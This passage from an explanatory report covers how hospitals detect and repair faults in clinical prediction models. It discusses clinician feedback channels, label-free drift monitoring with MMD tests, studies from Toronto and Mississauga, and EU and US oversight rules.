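(The paper calls this a 30-month period, although the dates span 41 months.) Together, the hospitals received 623,270 override comments, 236 times the 2,639 submitted through the rating form. Rubins and colleagues think this is because the override box is part of clinicians' existing work, whereas the form requires an extra step. A hospital that offered only the form might conclude that its staff had little to say about the alerts.

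More comments also mean more work. Mass General Brigham received roughly 440 override comments per working day, and its team spent about an hour a day reviewing them, or about eight seconds each. When necessary, the team spent another half hour checking patients' charts more closely. A program based on the "cranky comments" study helped by processing the comments before the team reviewed them.

Many comments weren't complaints. In a sample drawn equally from the two channels, 22% explained why an alert didn't suit a particular patient, 19% said it should not have appeared, and 14% said it had gone to the wrong person. Some users typed their passwords into the override box. Others wrote messages such as "implant is MRI compatible", apparently expecting the MRI staff to read them, although the software never sent the staff the comments.

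The rating form produced far fewer comments, but they were more often about faults in the alerts, and they arrived faster. In one case, staff were preparing instructions for an alert about a group of antidepressants that can interact with anesthesia. To get a screenshot, they changed the rule to make the alert appear for every adult, and accidentally released it hospital-wide. Complaints arrived through the form within minutes of the clinics opening. The team corrected the rule within four hours of its release, after the alert had appeared in 2,042 patient encounters. The help desk passed on the same complaint much later.

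In another case, a single comment led to a correction. An alert warned anesthesiologists that a patient about to have heart surgery had not received a beta-blocker, and a user objected that the patient had received one. The team found that the alert's drug list omitted carvedilol. After they added it, the alert appeared 97% less often.

The team's response to complaints about a set of rule-based sepsis alerts is harder to judge. Users kept reporting that their patients didn't have sepsis and that they didn't understand why the alerts had appeared. The team decided the main problem was a lack of explanation, so they added the risk factors, vital signs and laboratory values behind each alert. Clinicians seemed to consider this an improvement, but the alerts appeared as often as before. The new text may have helped users recognize false alerts, but Rubins and colleagues give no figures on the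 alerts' accuracy. If the alerts had come from a learned model that had lost accuracy, better explanations could have reduced the complaints without correcting the fault.

After an investigation, the team tried to tell the user who had commented what they had found and what they were doing about it, as the 2021 letter recommends. Users were often grateful. The study doesn't show what share of faults the comments revealed, because nobody searched independently for the rest.

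It also has two limitations that matter for dataset shift. Both channels are attached to alerts, so a nurse can't use them to report an alert that never appeared. The study also excluded predictive models because the two hospital systems, though they took feedback unusually seriously, had not yet set up an equivalent channel for doctors to report doubts about those models' scores.

### From a complaint to a repair

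Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, write that model maintenance has long relied by default on users' complaints. They want this to be the last resort, because patients may be at risk before anyone notices a fault, and clinicians who lose trust in a model may not regain it. They recommend that hospitals also choose models less sensitive to change, have a team track upcoming changes, and monitor models automatically. A team that knew about the new lactate code could have updated the link before the software update and prevented the problem the nurse reported.

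Davis and colleagues still want hospitals to listen to users, because user reports can reveal problems unrelated to accuracy, such as a prediction that now arrives too late in a nurse's routine to be useful. Reports can also alert the technical team to a changed code it has overlooked.

The right repair depends on the cause. For the lactate fault, a programmer has to enter the new code, and the model can stay as it is. Retraining it on recent data would be a mistake, because the data would show the same normal lactate value for every patient. The retrained model would learn to predict without lactate, and the sick patients would still be hard to find.

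If only the prevalence has changed, the hospital can keep the model and apply the single output adjustment described earlier. After a concept shift, the hospital has to retrain the model, and may have to wait months for enough outcomes to do so.

Switching the model off is quicker, but it has a drawback too. In the clinic where the PPV fell to 20%, the model still detected 24 of the 30 patients with the condition. If the staff relied on it to find them, switching it off could do more harm than the false alerts did.

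Hospitals therefore have to decide in advance who can override a single output, who can suspend a tool across a unit, and who can decide that it is safe to use again. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) distinguishes between these three actions. A nurse can usually do only the first. In Michigan, the committee had the authority to pause the sepsis alerts, which is partly why the nurses' reports had an effect within weeks.

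### How label-free monitoring works

A hospital can also look for changes without waiting for a complaint. Label-free monitoring compares a model's current inputs or outputs with earlier ones, and doesn't require knowing what happened to the patients. The basic procedure is:

1. Choose a reference window, such as the patients from a period when the model was known to work.
2. Collect the data of recent patients and compare them with the reference using a statistical test.
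3. Set a threshold for how surprising a difference must be to raise an alarm.
4. Investigate each alarm.

Automatic monitoring can easily detect the empty lactate field, which is hard to notice at the bedside. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients in the reference window had a lactate result. One of the hospital's two analyzers then starts sending results under a new code, and the model's program finds a result for only 30 of the next 200 patients, so the share falls from 30% to 15%. If nothing had changed, a difference this large would occur less than once in 10,000 comparisons. A large hospital might admit 200 patients in a couple of days, so the monitor could raise an alarm before most nurses had seen a strange score.

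The reference window affects which changes a monitor detects. If the window covers only January, the monitor may raise an alarm in July because fewer patients have flu. If the window is always the previous month, the monitor can miss a slow change. Sepsis diagnoses in California almost tripled between 2000 and 2010, but the average rise was less than 1% a month.

Setting the threshold involves a tradeoff, because a more sensitive monitor raises more false alarms. If each test had the usual 5% chance of a false alarm (p < 0.05), a monitor that tested 91 inputs separately every week would average between four and five false alarms a week even if nothing had changed. Technicians would soon learn to ignore them, as clinicians do with alerts.

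One solution is to test all the data together. A common method is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which uses a measure of how similar two patients are:

MMD² = average similarity within the reference group + average similarity within the new group − 2 × average similarity between the groups.

If both groups come from the same population, the new patients resemble the reference patients about as much as they resemble each other, so the MMD is close to zero. To find out how large an MMD could arise by chance, the computer repeatedly mixes all the patients, divides them at random into two groups and recalculates the MMD. The p-value is the share of these random divisions with an MMD at least as large as the one between the actual groups.

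### Seven hospitals in Toronto

Subasri and colleagues applied this method to their mortality model for the Toronto hospitals. The model made a new prediction for each patient every 24 hours. To choose a monitor, they added random noise to the data or swapped inputs, and compared how well different combinations of methods detected the changes. The best combination applied the MMD test to the model's outputs. They then ran it on 14-day windows, because the average patient stayed for just under two weeks, and moved the window forward one day at a time.

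The monitor detected differences between age groups, between types of hospital and between patients admitted from different places, such as nursing homes. It detected no significant difference between men and women. It also detected the changes in the numbers of BNP and D-dimer tests, but not the switch to high-sensitivity troponin.

Both changes in testing came with a loss of accuracy for some patients. After the change in BNP tests, the AUC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system, and after the change in D-dimer tests, it fell by 0.16 for those with digestive diseases. However, Subasri and colleagues needed the patients' outcomes to establish this. The alarm alone would have told a hospital that something had changed, but not whether it was dangerous or for whom. (The paper gives inconsistent years for the two changes, so it is unclear which came first.)

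Monitoring can miss a short-lived shift if it averages over too long a period. When the researchers compared the whole pandemic period with the years before, they detected no shift, but with the 14-day windows they detected one in April 2020, during the first wave.

Subasri and colleagues also tested whether an alarm could trigger retraining automatically. This worked best when they checked 1,000 hospital stays at a time, used a threshold of p < 0.01, and retrained on the previous 60 days of data. Longer training periods made the model lose what it had learned from earlier patients. Retraining after an alarm worked better than retraining on a fixed schedule. They report that during the pandemic it raised the AUC by 0.44 compared with not retraining. This is hard to believe, because it would mean the old model's AUC was at most 0.56, barely better than guessing.

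The study used only stored records, so nobody had to investigate an alarm while caring for patients. It shows that a monitor can detect such changes, but not how a hospital would cope with the alarms.

### Chest X-rays during the first wave

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) compared label-free monitoring with tracking a model's accuracy. The study used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital system in Mississauga, near Toronto, and a neural network for detecting 14 findings such as pneumonia. One monitor compressed each image into 512 numbers and used the MMD test to compare these numbers between sets of images. Another compared the network's 14 outputs, and a third combined the two methods.

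When COVID-19 arrived, the network's average AUC hardly changed. The combined monitor detected the start and end of the first wave, though with a delay. Kore and colleagues conclude that performance is a poor proxy for drift, their term for shifts over time at the same hospitals.

Performance may still be a good measure of harm. If the network was still accurate, the alarm may have been about a harmless change. But a steady AUC could be misleading. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so good scores on them don't show whether the network was useful for the new disease. A program had also extracted the correct answers from radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that a shift can affect such programs too.

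Tracking accuracy can also fail when a hospital checks only a sample of patients. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that keeps checking 90 men and 10 women every month after most of its patients have become women. Suppose 90% of patients are now women, and the model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women. The true error rate would be about 19%, but the monthly check would still show about 9%. A monitor that compared the proportion of women among all patients with that in the reference data would reveal the problem.

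The monitors were also less sensitive to some shifts than to others. When Kore and colleagues replaced part of a sample of 4,000 images with images from a single age group, 5% from patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger the combined monitor, but it took 30% from patients aged 65 or over. The researchers don't know why, and they worry that such monitors could protect some groups of patients better than others.

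Small samples were a bigger problem. With 4,000 images, the combined monitor detected an influx of men only when the added men made up 40% of the sample. If half the patients were men before the influx, 70% would be men at that point. With 500 images, the p-value never fell below 0.1. A clinic that takes 40 chest X-rays a day would need 100 days to collect 4,000, and a busy radiologist might well notice such a change sooner.

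Clinicians had the advantage during the first wave. Kore and colleagues write that radiologists could plainly see the new pattern of lung disease and the drop in patients with other conditions. The monitor compared samples from separate 30-day blocks, so it could hardly have been as quick. A radiologist could also have named the cause, whereas Kore and colleagues say there is no reliable automatic way to find what caused an alarm.

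### Finding the harmful shifts

Researchers have tried to make alarms more informative by estimating whether a shift is likely to do harm. A simple approach uses the model's known accuracy in each patient group. Suppose the model is right for 90% of patients under 65 and 75% of older ones. When the two groups were equally large, its overall accuracy was 82.5%. If 80% of patients are now older, its expected accuracy is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 75% = 78%. The hospital can calculate this on the day the patients arrive, and raise an alarm only if the expected loss is large enough to matter. But the calculation assumes covariate shift, with the model as accurate within each age group as before.

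Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2023), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, propose a method that doesn't require knowing which groups matter. It trains additional models to agree with the original model on its training data but disagree with it as much as possible on the new patients. If they disagree much more on the new patients than on earlier patients set aside for comparison, the training data evidently don't settle what the right predictions for the new patients are. The original model may still be right about them, but there is less reason to rely on it.

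Other methods try to identify the kind of shift, since this determines the repair. The method of Roschewitz and colleagues is meant to distinguish prevalence shift from covariate shift, and to recognize when both have occurred. One part of the problem is estimating the new prevalence without outcomes. If only the prevalence has changed, then

new prevalence = (share of patients with an alert − false alert rate) / (sensitivity − false alert rate).

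The invented model has a sensitivity of 80% and a false alert rate of 10%. If it now raises an alert for 11.4% of patients, the prevalence should be (11.4 − 10)/(80 − 10), or 2%. The monitor can then select reference patients so that 2% of them have the condition, and compare their data with the current patients' data. If the two groups match, a change in prevalence is enough to explain the shift, but if they still differ, something else has also changed.

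The formula can mislead if the hospital skips this second comparison. Suppose the share of patients with an alert rises from 17% to 31%. According to the formula, prevalence has risen from 10% to 30%, so the hospital should adjust the model's predicted risks upward. But a new virus that causes fever could produce the same increase by raising the false alert rate from 10% to about 26% while prevalence stays at 10%. Then the predicted risks are already too high for many patients, and the adjustment would raise them further. A doctor who knows about the virus could suggest the right explanation immediately.

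Methods of this kind can't detect a change that doesn't alter the model's inputs. In England, heart disease became less common among people with the same recorded risk factors. The old model's predictions became too high, but patients' ages, blood pressures and cholesterol levels could have stayed the same, so only data on patients' outcomes could show the error.

Hospitals still have little guidance on choosing among these methods. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a 2024 review, found 39 relevant sources. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. The only guideline it found contained limited advice on metrics and statistical methods. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of reviews, still lists open questions about which metrics should trigger action and how to check calibration when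 outcomes are late or scarce.

### What each detector misses

Clinicians and monitors fail in different places, as examples from earlier sections show.

| What happens | Label-free monitor | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Some lactate results no longer reach the model | Likely to detect it within days | May see odd low scores, but easily miss them |
| Doctors order fewer D-dimer tests | Detected it in Toronto | Each doctor knows only their own orders |
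| COVID-19 changes the chest X-rays | Detected it late in Mississauga | Obvious to radiologists |
| A practice gains elderly smokers, but the model stays accurate for them | Raises an alarm about a harmless change | Notice the new patients, but see no fault |
| Heart disease becomes rarer among people with the same risk factors | Can't detect it from the inputs | Can't detect it from one caseload |
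| An alert goes to the wrong member of staff | No change in the model's data | Users complain |

Monitors also depend on what staff record. If nurses start giving a treatment but don't enter it in a field the monitor uses, the monitor has nothing to compare. A doctor who sees that a patient is confused or struggling to breathe may know a score is too low long before anyone enters the symptoms in the record.

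Clinicians' reports and automatic monitoring can therefore be more useful together. Suppose, as before, that there is a 2% chance that the model's PPV has fallen to 20%. Suppose also that the monitor would raise an alarm 80% of the time if the PPV had fallen, and 5% of the time if it hadn't. An alarm then multiplies the odds of a fault by 16. On its own, it raises the chance of a fault from 2% to about 25%. After one nurse's report, it raises the chance from 3% to about 33%, and after two, from 19% to about 79%.

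This assumes that the alarm and the reports don't share a harmless cause, but sometimes they do. For example, cancelling elective surgery in 2020 could have changed the inputs and given nurses more alerts even if the model remained accurate. A hospital that treated the alarm and the reports as independent evidence would be too confident that the model had failed.

Clinicians can contribute most after an alarm, by helping to find the cause. If a monitor shows that D-dimer results became scarce on March 3, a technician can check whether a code changed that day. If it didn't, the laboratory manager may know that the hospital adopted new rules for ordering the test. Explaining the drop is easier than judging whether a risk score has become less accurate, because the manager only has to remember what happened in the laboratory.

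### What the rules require

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body has to assess the device before sale. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of a system must be able to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. The article does not require that clinicians actually notice faults.

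Article 26 requires organizations that use the system, such as hospitals, to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system according to the developer's instructions and ensure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative for its purpose. A hospital that let an update empty the lactate field could struggle to show that it had met the input data requirement.

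If a hospital has reason to believe that the system presents a risk to patients' health, it must suspend use of the system and inform the developer or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them. Six months of logs is enough to investigate a sudden fault, but would not reach back to the start of a fault like the one in Boston's amiodarone reminder, which lasted more than three years.

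As adopted, the Act applies these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028 at the latest.

American rules require less of hospitals. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires them to report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused or contributed to. They don't have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody, so a hospital could discover that most of a model's alerts had become false and not have to report it. After a meeting of its advisory committee in November 2024, the FDA asked the public how to measure and evaluate how AI devices perform in real use.

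The FDA, which has authorized more than 1,600 devices with AI, has also given ECRI a contract to help develop a way of evaluating such devices in hospitals. Marcus Schabacker, who heads ECRI, announced the contract in November 2026 and said that ECRI was looking for hospitals to take part, but gave no timetable. According to a Taiwanese news report, *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* (康, 2026), the hospitals will provide 12 months of data, ECRI will test some devices in its own laboratory, and a public website will show the results. Comparing the same device across hospitals could reveal shifts that no single hospital has enough patients to detect, but this would not be possible for a model that a hospital has built for itself.

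ECRI now accepts reports about AI through its national network for reporting problems with medical devices, and Health Data Management reports that the first ones have arrived. The network gives clinicians another channel and can pool reports from different hospitals, but it can't replace someone at the nurse's own hospital who knows how the lactate result reaches the model.

Hospitals' own oversight of AI seems patchy. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) reports that about a quarter of American hospitals used FDA-cleared imaging AI in 2022, with little comprehensive piloting or monitoring. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians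 to keep overseeing the AI once it was in use.

Some of the 12 studies may have left out a formal oversight mechanism that existed, so they don't establish Yesil's conclusion that oversight ends when the software goes live. The sample is also small enough that, even if 22% of all such studies reported a formal mechanism, a random 12 would include none of them about one time in 20. Michigan's committee shows that some hospitals do have one. Still, if formal oversight were routine, at least a few of the 12 studies would probably have mentioned it.

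Simply giving clinicians more to watch for may not help. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarizes a proposal by the legal scholar Nicholson Price that regulators and hospitals give rushed clinicians clear, limited roles in oversight, with training and support. For example, a hospital could ask nurses to report every change to the forms they fill in, and have technical staff find out which models use those forms.
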